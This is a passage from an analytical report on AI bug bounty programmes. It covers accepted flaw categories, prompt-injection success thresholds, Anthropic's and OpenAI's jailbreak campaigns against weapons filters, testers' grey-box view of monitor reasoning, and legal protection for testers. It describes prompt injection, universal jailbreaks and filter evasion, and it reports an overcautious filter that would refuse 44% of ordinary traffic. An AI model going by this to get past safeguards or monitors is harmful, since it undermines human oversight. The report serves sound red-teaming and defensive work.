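| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction, or copying a confidential model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
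| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations, or made-up statements | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so two or three new policies could change the result for jailbreaks, but the pattern is still informative. Companies consistently accepted failures they described by the security rule broken, and often rejected those they described by a method or by the content of an answer. Part of the difference is only in the labels, since a prompt injection that exposes a customer's address is also improper access to data. A participant with such a finding would do well to mention the data exposure in the report's title and describe the injection further down.

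Eight companies justified their exclusions by saying that the failures had no demonstrable impact, and seven by saying that the model was behaving as expected. Five said that the failures were hard to reproduce, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not fix the problem directly. "Expected behaviour" is the weakest of these reasons, because a failure can be both common and harmful. But it makes some sense for a bounty, since the operator would otherwise pay for reports of something it already knew.

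The objection that some failures can't be fully repaired is more serious. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security hole, which needs closing, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. A model that can write persuasive letters can also write persuasive scams. Google does not want to remove the model's ability to write letters, so it can only add protections that make large-scale misuse harder. That is a reason to pay for ways around a particular protection and not for every harmful letter the model writes.

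Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies put such problems in scope. Academic security research had a similar gap, since most papers were about technical attacks. Policies also tended to come late. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company explicitly put the problem in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Prompt injection appeared in a policy sooner, in 2020, when the software company Asana agreed to consider reports of it.

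The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The database depends heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist answer than a data leak that a company fixed quietly. Companies may also have been handling these problems through private programmes or their own testing, which the study could not measure. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track harmful content through separate reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products. They do not conclude that bounties should cover all of it.

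### Must an attack work half the time?

OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections excludes many attacks that a criminal would be happy to use.

If each try of an attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once in 59 tries. If the attack is an instruction on a popular web page and 10,000 users' agents each read it once, it will hijack about 500 of them.

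| Success rate per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success | Expected victims among 10,000 exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

Only the attack in the top row meets OpenAI's threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people an attack can reach. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches 100 people would hijack about 60 agents and qualify for payment, while the attack with 500 victims would not.

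Repeated attempts at an attack are not always independent. An attack might work on every user who has a certain setting turned on and on nobody else. If 5% of users have that setting, an attacker who targets 10,000 users still gets about 500 victims, but 59 attempts on the same unaffected user would all fail. An operator should therefore test across different accounts and settings before calling an attack unreliable.

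The forum post calls the threshold far too high and suggests that a single success might be enough. Its example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. This is true of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's 50% rule applies to prompt injection. The reason for a lower threshold there is that the attacker can often reach thousands of people at once and does not care which of them become victims.

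OpenAI still has good reasons not to pay for a single success. A participant could run a script a thousand times, discard 999 failures and submit the one strange result. The operator might never see that result again, and would struggle to tell whether a repair had worked. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence that a repair has lowered the success rate requires five clean runs for an attack that used to work half the time, 59 for one that worked 5% of the time, and about 3,000 for one that worked once in a thousand.

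The rule is also less strict than it looks. According to the forum post, OpenAI's detailed rules on Bugcrowd accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the participant can show that the result was not a fluke. A serious attack with a 5% success rate could therefore qualify. But a participant cannot know in advance whether OpenAI will accept it, so she may reasonably spend her time on something else.

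A threshold of half is also hard to measure. Suppose a triager tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will fail this test 38% of the time, and one with a rate of 40%, which should fail, will pass 37% of the time. Operators should say how many tries they will make, since otherwise the outcome depends partly on when the triager stops.

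Alternatively, the operator could run the attack 100 more times itself and require at least two successes. An attack that works 5% of the time would pass this test about 96% of the time, while one that works once in a thousand tries would pass only about 0.5% of the time. This excludes nearly all flukes and keeps the attack with 500 victims. The operator could then set the severity based on the success rate, the number of people exposed and the harm to each victim.

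The drawback is the computing time. A hundred chatbot replies need little, but if an agent takes ten minutes to complete a purchase, a hundred tries take almost 17 hours for every report. The operator could first ask participants for a recording of several successes, and run the full test only on reports of failures with serious consequences. This approach seems better than a 50% cut-off for attacks that can spread through a public web page or a mass e-mail. The 50% cut-off is easier to defend for an attack that must target one person repeatedly, because the victim may notice the failed attempts.

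### Bias, false statements and harm to society

None of the four public bounties promises to pay for an answer merely because it is false or prejudiced. HackerOne says AI safety testing can cover bias and made-up facts, but its examples of sensible exclusions include "harmless hallucinations" and bias "without security impact". An operator that copied those exclusions would rule out most of the failures people complain about.

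Operators can write precise rules about content if they choose the questions in advance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a campaign in which participants had to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail, though judges could still disagree about what "detailed" meant.

The same approach would work for some false statements. The company with the shopping agent could list facts that the agent must get right, such as prices, return deadlines and whether a cake contains nuts. It could pay when a plainly worded question produces the same wrong answer in at least 10 of 100 new conversations. The rule should exclude cases where the participant first talked the agent into the error. It would not cover false statements about facts that nobody had thought to list, so the company would still need an unpaid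 channel for reporting those.

Bias is harder because a single answer can rarely prove it. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that flaws in machine learning must meet standards of statistical validity, and that concerns about bias extend beyond the usual meaning of a security vulnerability. They propose a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for reporting such problems. For a bounty, a valid report would therefore need to contain a dataset and a test that others can repeat, rather than just a screenshot.

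Suppose a hiring assistant recommends 50% of applicants with one group of names and 45% of equally qualified applicants with another. If the assistant treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would still appear in about half of tests with 100 applications per group, but in only about one in 600 tests with 2,000 per group. A usable rule would therefore specify the groups, the decision to compare, the smallest gap that earns payment and the number of applications. The operator should repeat the test on new applications, because a participant who compares enough groups will find a large gap by luck.

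The operator still has to choose what fair treatment means. It might require equal recommendation rates for each group, or equal rates of mistakes, and an assistant can meet one standard while failing the other. Participants can't settle this by testing. Twitter faced a similar difficulty in its 2021 contest, and the Pentagon later ran its own bias bounty. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gives participants a sample query for testing bias, which at least shows them where to begin.

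Most harms to society do not fit into a bounty. If companion chatbots make people lonelier over several years, a participant cannot demonstrate this on a test account, and there may be no single answer that counts as a failure. In its clause for other flaws, OpenAI asks for a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy, and this problem has neither. An operator can sometimes pay for a small, checkable part of a larger harm, such as a chatbot that repeatedly gives voters the wrong election date. Researchers would need the companies' usage data to find out whether chatbots are making voters less well informed overall. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies share data so that outsiders can study such harms.

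## Choosing participants and giving them access and legal protection

The company with the shopping agent can let almost anybody take part, because the worst thing a participant is likely to learn is how to make the agent buy the wrong item. A company testing whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent has more reason to check who is applying.

### Open entry or vetting

Open entry brings in more people with more varied backgrounds. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 20 participants have an 18% chance of finding it and 200 have an 87% chance. But 20 specialists with a 10% chance each would do about as well as the 200, and would probably send far fewer reports. Having many participants therefore matters most when the operator can't tell in advance who will be good at the task, as is often the case with chatbots.

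Vetting gives the operator some control over the forbidden questions, the attacks that work, and the answers the model then gives. The questions are the easiest to make safe. For its first campaign, Anthropic chose questions that were safe to know, although good answers to them would have been dangerous. An operator could go further and train its filter to block a harmless subject, such as the bakery's recipes, then let the public attack it. Nobody would learn anything dangerous from the answers, but a successful attack might also work on the filter for weapons, so the operator would still have to keep the attacks private until it had a fix.

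Vetting also takes time, and it is a weak test of character because an applicant with bad intentions can write a thoughtful paragraph about ethics. Asking applicants for their employer or university, as OpenAI does, makes lying harder but puts hobbyists at a disadvantage. Vetting is better at limiting how many people see dangerous material and at letting the operator know whom to contact if any leaks.

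Organizers can also respond more easily to a small group. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company admitted only invited people so that it could give them timely feedback.

### Anthropic's campaigns

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, an August 2024 announcement, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard the company had not yet released. Anthropic already ran a private bounty on its released models through HackerOne. The new safeguard was a pair of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as the model wrote it.

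About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, nearly all of them through the public application form. Its model Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic took the people with the highest scores. Anthropic counted 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the filters blocked them at least three times. An operator that wants 100 active participants may need to invite 200 or more.

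The campaign lasted two months. An answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to any of the ten forbidden questions counted if it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the filters were arranged, and for most of the campaign they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine got substantive answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and none got all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, and four succeeded on the hardest.

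Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400, and paid $95,000 in total. That is about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 across the interval. The estimate depends on a survey in which 69 participants reported their own hours, which they may have exaggerated. Almost $3,000 of the total went to people for answering the survey.

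The filters, however, were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Customers would not have accepted a product that refused so much, so the campaign showed only that an impractically strict filter could withstand this much effort. One report had also looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a while after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic reasonably didn't count this against the filters, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

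A week-long public demo in February 2025 had a different result. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by safeguards, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

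It is unclear whether open entry explains this, because too much else had changed. The demo covered fewer questions, and participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas people in the private campaign usually had one retry. Still, the demo cost less than the private campaign and found what the private campaign had not. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty on the first filters, probably the one from the demo.

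The next private campaign opened in May 2025, with a top reward of $25,000. It began with people from the first campaign and also accepted new applications. Participants tested an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved them to a continuing private programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also invited reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had seen on social media or other public forums.

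Anthropic published results in January 2026, grouped by filter system rather than by campaign. Participants now faced eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk" flaw if, on more than five of them, it got at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. The last column of the table counts attacks that met that standard on all eight.

| Filter system | Model it guarded | Requests sent | High-risk flaws | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
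|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The finders of the four attacks that passed all eight questions on the oldest system reported spending 27 hours on average, and the single such attack on the next system took 100 hours. For the final version, Anthropic estimated the total effort at 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Anthropic did not disclose the total payout or number of participants for these later tests, and it gave total hours only for the final version, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per flaw.

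Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row of the table, even though Anthropic had vetted them for skill. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. An operator should probably have at least one specialist team attack the same system before taking a lack of bounty findings as a good sign.

Anthropic's announcements of these campaigns set out no confidentiality terms, unlike OpenAI's.

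### OpenAI's campaigns

OpenAI has run private bounties on biological risk since July 2025. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within weeks on nearly the same terms.

| Campaign | Applications | Testing | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 to 29 July 2025 | From 29 July 2025, no end date announced | Ten questions | $25,000 |
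| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025, no end date announced | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five questions, in the Codex desktop app only | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| Continuing programme | Rolling, from July 2026 | No end date | A set biosafety challenge, on GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 |

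OpenAI invites some biological red teamers it already trusts and reviews applications from others. In 2025 the application form required a name, an affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan. All accepted participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three campaigns explicitly covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Even participants who found nothing therefore could not publish what they had tried.

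The top reward in the first three campaigns was for the first participant to get every question answered with a single prompt in a new chat. From GPT-5 onwards, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. The two 2025 campaigns offered another $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) lists no prize for using several prompts, only smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. The testing dates come from heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

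Cutting the test from ten questions to five may have made it much easier. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it will pass all ten 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. But OpenAI may have kept the five hardest questions, and it hasn't explained the change.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 campaign into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). GPT-5.5 went out of scope after 27 July. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 campaign did not have to apply again. With a continuing programme, an operator doesn't have to vet people again for every model, and participants can start testing a new model as soon as it comes into scope.

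OpenAI has published no results from any of these campaigns, including the number of participants, the hours they spent, the total paid, and whether anyone won. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract stronger participants, or because several people had succeeded and it wanted more successes. Without results, the campaigns provide almost no public evidence about the models, though they may have been very useful to OpenAI. The company could publish these figures without revealing any prompts.

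### How much participants can see

Participants who test the public product work under the same conditions as an ordinary attacker, so a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. They learn little from a refusal, because they usually can't tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. They may also lose their accounts after many failed attempts. Public access is enough for finding failures that ordinary customers could run into.

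Test accounts let participants fail as often as they like and attack a pretend victim. For example, a company with a shopping agent should give each participant one account for a shopper and one for a dishonest shop, with pretend money. The participant could then show that the shopper's agent places an order because of text on the shop's page, without taking anyone's real money. On public accounts, participants could only test the agent on themselves unless they broke the rules.

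Free access attracts people who just want to use the model. Anthropic at first gave participants credits they could spend on its models generally, then switched to a special version of the guarded model that used no credits, partly to prevent misuse. When it counted requests, it excluded participants whose requests the filters refused 5% of the time or less, since they may not have been attacking the system. Counting them would have made the system seem to withstand more attacks than it had.

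A model without safeguards lets a tester check how useful a jailbreak is. Some attacks get past a filter but make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. A tester who has only the guarded model may mistake a muddled answer for a dangerous one, or the reverse. But an unguarded model will answer dangerous questions with no attack at all, so it is hard to justify giving one to bounty participants. Anthropic kept its unguarded model in house and used the answers to write marking schemes. In later campaigns it gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes, which improved the reports.

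The most revealing access short of joining the staff is a view of the filter's decisions. Testers call this grey-box access because they can see part of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the access that four private red-teaming organisations received from 3 June 2026. They could see in real time how the filters labelled each attempt, and could read the written reasoning of the model that acts as the final monitor. If the monitor dismissed a request as homework, a tester could read that and build on it, while someone using the public product would have to guess at the monitor's reasoning.

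Britain's AI Security Institute could see the same information, as well as the exact wording of the policy. In every round of testing up to the launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The two had already worked together in 2025. According to OpenAI, they met about once a week while the institute tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's findings. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports.

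OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations with grey-box access found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To count, an attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work, so the testers may have found weaker attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted attacks much better than the company's earlier models.

A jailbreak that took an expert three hours with a view of the filter might take weeks without it, so the three hours are a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. The finished jailbreak, however, may work for anybody who gets hold of it. To find things to repair, an operator should give trusted people as much of a view as it is willing to risk. If it wants to estimate the effort a real attack would take, it needs some participants who see only the public product, and it should report the two groups separately.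 None of OpenAI's published terms for its biological bounties promises participants a view of the filter.

### What attracts participants and what puts them off

The best evidence on this comes from people who look for ordinary software bugs. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them about bounties, which gave 54 factors. They then had 159 hunters rate the factors and interviewed 24 to learn why.

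Money was bug hunters' main reason both for hunting bugs and for choosing one programme over another. They also looked closely at a programme's scope, because it helped them judge how likely they were to find something. They cared a lot about opportunities to learn, but much less about reputation than earlier research had suggested.

Bug hunters' biggest complaint was communication with the people who grade reports and decide on payment. Some operators replied slowly, some disputed how serious a bug was, and hunters were often unhappy with how platforms triaged reports and tried to mediate disputes. The work is flexible, but irregular pay made it stressful. Hunters liked public dashboards and simple ways to submit reports and get paid. They also cared about legal safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith testers from legal action and account bans.

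A non-disclosure agreement may deter AI jailbreakers more than professional bug hunters, because many jailbreakers are academics who need to publish or hobbyists who enjoy showing off a result. The study's participants had stuck with bounties, so it probably underestimates whatever drove others away. Their main complaint should still apply to jailbreakers, because disputes over grading are, if anything, harder to settle for jailbreaks.

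By this standard, OpenAI's terms have a good top reward and a clear task, but they are weaker on certainty, because a participant who gets four answers out of five cannot know whether she will be paid anything. Anthropic handled this better by scaling payment to the number of questions answered. It also told participants which answers had passed, so they learned something even from a failed report.

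### The legal risk to testers

Large AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass safeguards, so jailbreaking usually violates them. The most likely penalty is a ban. OpenAI may review accounts that repeatedly ask for forbidden biological help or try to chain together software exploits, and depending on what it finds, it can monitor them more closely, restrict what they can do, or suspend or ban them. The company admits that this process is imprecise and will flag some legitimate security work. A good-faith tester who makes many attempts looks much like a criminal. If she also uses the account for her job, a ban can cost her more than the bounty would have paid.

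In the United States, the most serious legal worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has, and violators can face criminal charges and lawsuits from some victims. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he did not violate the Act by misusing information he was allowed to access.

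By the same reasoning, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account probably does not violate the Act. But the Court left open whether a written contract can limit access the way a password does. The risk rises sharply if she uses a prompt injection to read a stranger's e-mail, because she has no right to that data. It also rises if she opens a new account after the company has banned her and told her to stay away. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

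In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests a hiring assistant for bias.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate problem because Section 1201 forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a company might argue that a login system or a filter around its model is such a measure. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which activities to exempt. Good-faith security research already has an exemption, with conditions, but research into bias or harmful answers may not count as security research.

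In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a section 1201 exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea. The head of the Copyright Office agreed that the research was important but recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. Her main reason was that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not have removed those obstacles.

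The refusal did not change whether AI testing is legal, and the exemptions from that round run until October 2027. The reasoning is persuasive up to a point, since no copyright exemption would restore a banned tester's account. But an exemption would have given some comfort to researchers whose universities' lawyers worry about section 1201, and it's hard to see whom it would have harmed.

### Promises from companies and protection by law

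A company can remove much of this risk for its own systems by publishing a safe harbour. A good one states that the company considers testing within the rules authorized, will not sue over it under computer crime or copyright law, and waives any terms of service that conflict with the bounty. For AI systems, the company should also promise either not to ban the accounts participants use for testing or to restore them quickly if an automated system bans them.

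Many older safe harbours leave out that last promise, and many cover only security flaws. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to offer legal protection and protection from account suspension for good-faith safety research, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. They also wanted someone outside the company to help decide who is acting in good faith, because a company might otherwise deny access to its critics.

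In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research to go with its older one for security research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not take legal action over it, waive conflicting terms, and support the researcher if someone else makes a claim. It covers only systems the company controls.

The shopping agent's owner can authorize attacks on the agent, but not attacks that hide instructions on a real florist's website, so the owner should provide imitation shops for the contest. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may ban participants for breaking its terms. The owner should get the company's written permission before the contest starts, or run the whole contest through the owner's own account with the company and warn the company beforehand.

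A statutory safe harbour can protect testers from prosecutors and third parties, which no company can do. It also applies when a company has no bounty or dislikes the research. Belgium's, in force since 2023, protects people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and do not publish without approval. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

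These laws deal with breaking into computer systems, so they help the person who hijacks an agent more than the person who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. They also don't oblige a company to let anyone keep an account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for good-faith research, so testers depend on the Justice Department's policy, which a later administration could withdraw, and on whatever each company has promised. For someone who wants to test a model without an invitation, the company's promise is usually more useful, because she is much more likely to lose her account than to be prosecuted. The company can change its terms, so it is worth saving a copy on the day she starts.

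## Setting the rewards

A participant deciding whether to spend a week and a half on the shopping agent should consider her expected earnings more than the top reward. Suppose the owner offers $10,000 for a hijack. She thinks she has a 20% chance of finding one in 60 hours, and a 75% chance that the owner will accept it. The offer is worth $1,500 to her, or $25 an hour. Clearer rules that raised the chance of acceptance to 95% would be worth as much to her as raising the reward to about $12,700.

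Rewards also affect what people look for. If a serious hijack pays $10,000 and takes 60 hours to find, while a trivial failure pays $500 and takes one hour, a sensible participant will look for trivial failures because they pay three times as much per hour, and doubling both rewards won't change that.

The operator competes with other programmes for the bug hunter's time, and sometimes with illicit buyers for what she finds. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties but want only a few types of bug. Few operators could match those prices. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, suggest making the legal sale quick and predictable instead, much as Apple drew customers away from pirated music with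 cheap, easy downloads. This won't work on everyone, because someone who can hijack the shopping agent could open a flower shop and use the hijack herself instead of selling it.

### Google's July 2024 increase

The best evidence on what higher rewards achieve comes from Google's main bug bounty programme. Its rewards had barely changed since 2013, but in July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. The reward for a cross-site scripting bug in one of its most sensitive applications rose from $7,500 to $20,000, while rewards for the least important systems stayed about the same.

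Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, used the company's own records from January 2023 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and bugs from grants and in-person events, they had 957 bugs from 487 participants. They compared these with 367 bugs from 199 participants in two Google programmes whose reward rates had not changed, one for abuse risks and one for open-source software.

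They first compared the average monthly number of bugs before and after the increase. Then they fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to those after, and measured the gap between the lines at the date of the change. A sudden jump there is better evidence than a difference in averages, which could come from a slow rise already under way. They also tested whether the slope had changed, in case participants needed months to find anything.

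Finally, they calculated elasticities, which here are the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. With an elasticity of 0.24, for example, a 10% higher average reward goes with 2.4% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
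| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit, reviewers' mark for exceptional reports | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier, systems with global impact | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The top-tier counts in the table are estimates from that tier's share of all bugs. By these estimates, Google had been getting about one such bug every three months, which is why 7.24 looks so impressive and its interval is so wide. Another doubling of pay is unlikely to multiply the number by nearly as much. The published reward tables also show that Google redrew its categories when it raised pay, so some of the jump may come from how reviewers labelled bugs. For high-merit reports, the interval includes values well below 1, so the number of reports may have grown more slowly than the pay.

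The test for a sudden jump best supports the top-tier result, a gap of 2.34 bugs a month. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. The result for high-merit reports was weaker, at about 7%. The test could not distinguish the jump from chance for high-severity bugs or for all bugs together. The comparison programmes had no statistically significant increase in any type.

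### Who found the extra bugs

People who had already taken part in the programme found a larger share of the top-tier and high-merit bugs after July 2024, so the higher rewards seem to have drawn some of them towards those bugs. Bugs in ordinary Google applications, a middle tier, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven, even though the rewards for them had also risen.

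The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and none of these had moved from another Google programme. Wang and colleagues think there are two kinds of participant. Professionals depend on the income and go where it is highest. Others come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up, so a bigger reward makes little difference to them.

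The increase may not explain all of this. Google did not choose at random which programmes' rewards to raise, and there were only two other programmes for comparison. Google also started a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and some publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. They knew of no big change at competing programmes in those six months, but could not check every programme or broker. The supply of bugs may also have changed as Google changed its software.

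It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Total bugs kept growing in 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year, perhaps because participants had already found many of the ones they could find. By then, AI tools and new rewards at other companies had made the numbers hard to interpret.

### What one more bug cost

Before the increase, Google paid for 9.88 high-severity bugs a month at an average of $2,292 each, or about $22,600 a month. Afterwards it paid for 15.33 a month at an average of $7,558 each, or about $115,900. The additional 5.45 bugs a month cost about $93,200, or about $17,100 each.

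This is more than twice the average reward because Google also paid the new rates for bugs that it would have received anyway. About $41,200 of the extra money went on the additional 5.45 bugs, and about $52,000 on paying more for the other 9.88. In general, if *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the average rewards before and after, and *η* is the elasticity, the cost of each additional bug is

*R*₁ + *R*₀ / *η*

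The second term is the cost of paying more for bugs the operator was already getting, and it shrinks as elasticity rises. Average pay for high-merit reports went from $5,064 to $13,017, and each additional report cost about $16,800, only 29% above the new average. An operator that wants more reports of a scarce kind of flaw should therefore raise the reward for that kind alone.

The $17,100 is a rough estimate. Elasticities at the two ends of the interval would put the cost at about $11,500 and $36,200. The calculation also rests on the assumptions that the increase produced every additional bug and that Google set average pay directly. But average pay also rises when people send in better bugs, and in the comparison programmes it rose by 76% with no change in the rates.

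Whether $17,100 is a good price depends on how else the bug could be found. The same amount would pay a specialist for about 114 hours at the $150 an hour in the shopping agent's sample budget. The price does not include triage and repair.

### Keeping people on one model

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. Programmes with more participants found slightly more bugs per person. The number of bugs rose with the number of participants to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many participants found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This may be partly because well-known companies attract more participants and have more software to attack.

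A single participant, however, soon runs out of bugs to find in one programme. In any one programme, the frequency with which people reached their *k*th bug fell in proportion to *k*^−1.85, while their total earnings by then grew in proportion to *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives a rough index of expected payoff, *k*^−0.45, which by the tenth bug falls to about 35% of its starting value. Across all the programmes together, the index rose as *k*^0.19, so by the tenth bug it was about 55% above where it started. The index leaves out the hours people spent searching, for which Maillart and colleagues had no data, but it helps explain why a participant who has found nine bugs in one programme would look for the tenth in another.

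Bug hunters who leave a programme are likely to move to a newly launched one. In the study's basic model, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. Discoveries in the typical programme peaked within weeks and then declined in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme in its 52nd week gets about a fifth as many valid reports as in its first. Some programmes declined less, and Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, for reasons that were unclear from the data.

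Paying more for each successive bug would keep people looking longer, but the cost grows quickly, and Maillart and colleagues doubted that programmes could afford it for long. They recommended focusing on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who had already done well. They also suggested publicising major updates and briefly raising rewards when one comes out, so that the update works like a second launch. An operator with too many reports to check could lower rewards for a while.

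Updates to a generative model provide many such occasions. Whenever the shopping agent gains a new ability, such as paying by bank transfer, its owner could double the rewards for two weeks and invite people who have never tested the agent. The owner could also change the target, such as by asking testers to make the agent leak an address instead of making an unwanted purchase.

Economists have also proposed a reward that starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw. In theory, the operator pays no more than it needs to. But a participant who finds a hijack in the first week has a reason to wait for a larger reward, though someone else may report it first. While she waits, the shop's customers remain exposed. A short, unannounced bonus gives her less reason to delay reporting a flaw.

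### OpenAI's rates for security and for safety

A bounty's maximum reward can be much larger than most of its payments. OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, offered up to $20,000, but most early rewards were $200 to $300, according to Pringle's *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (2023). The company raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

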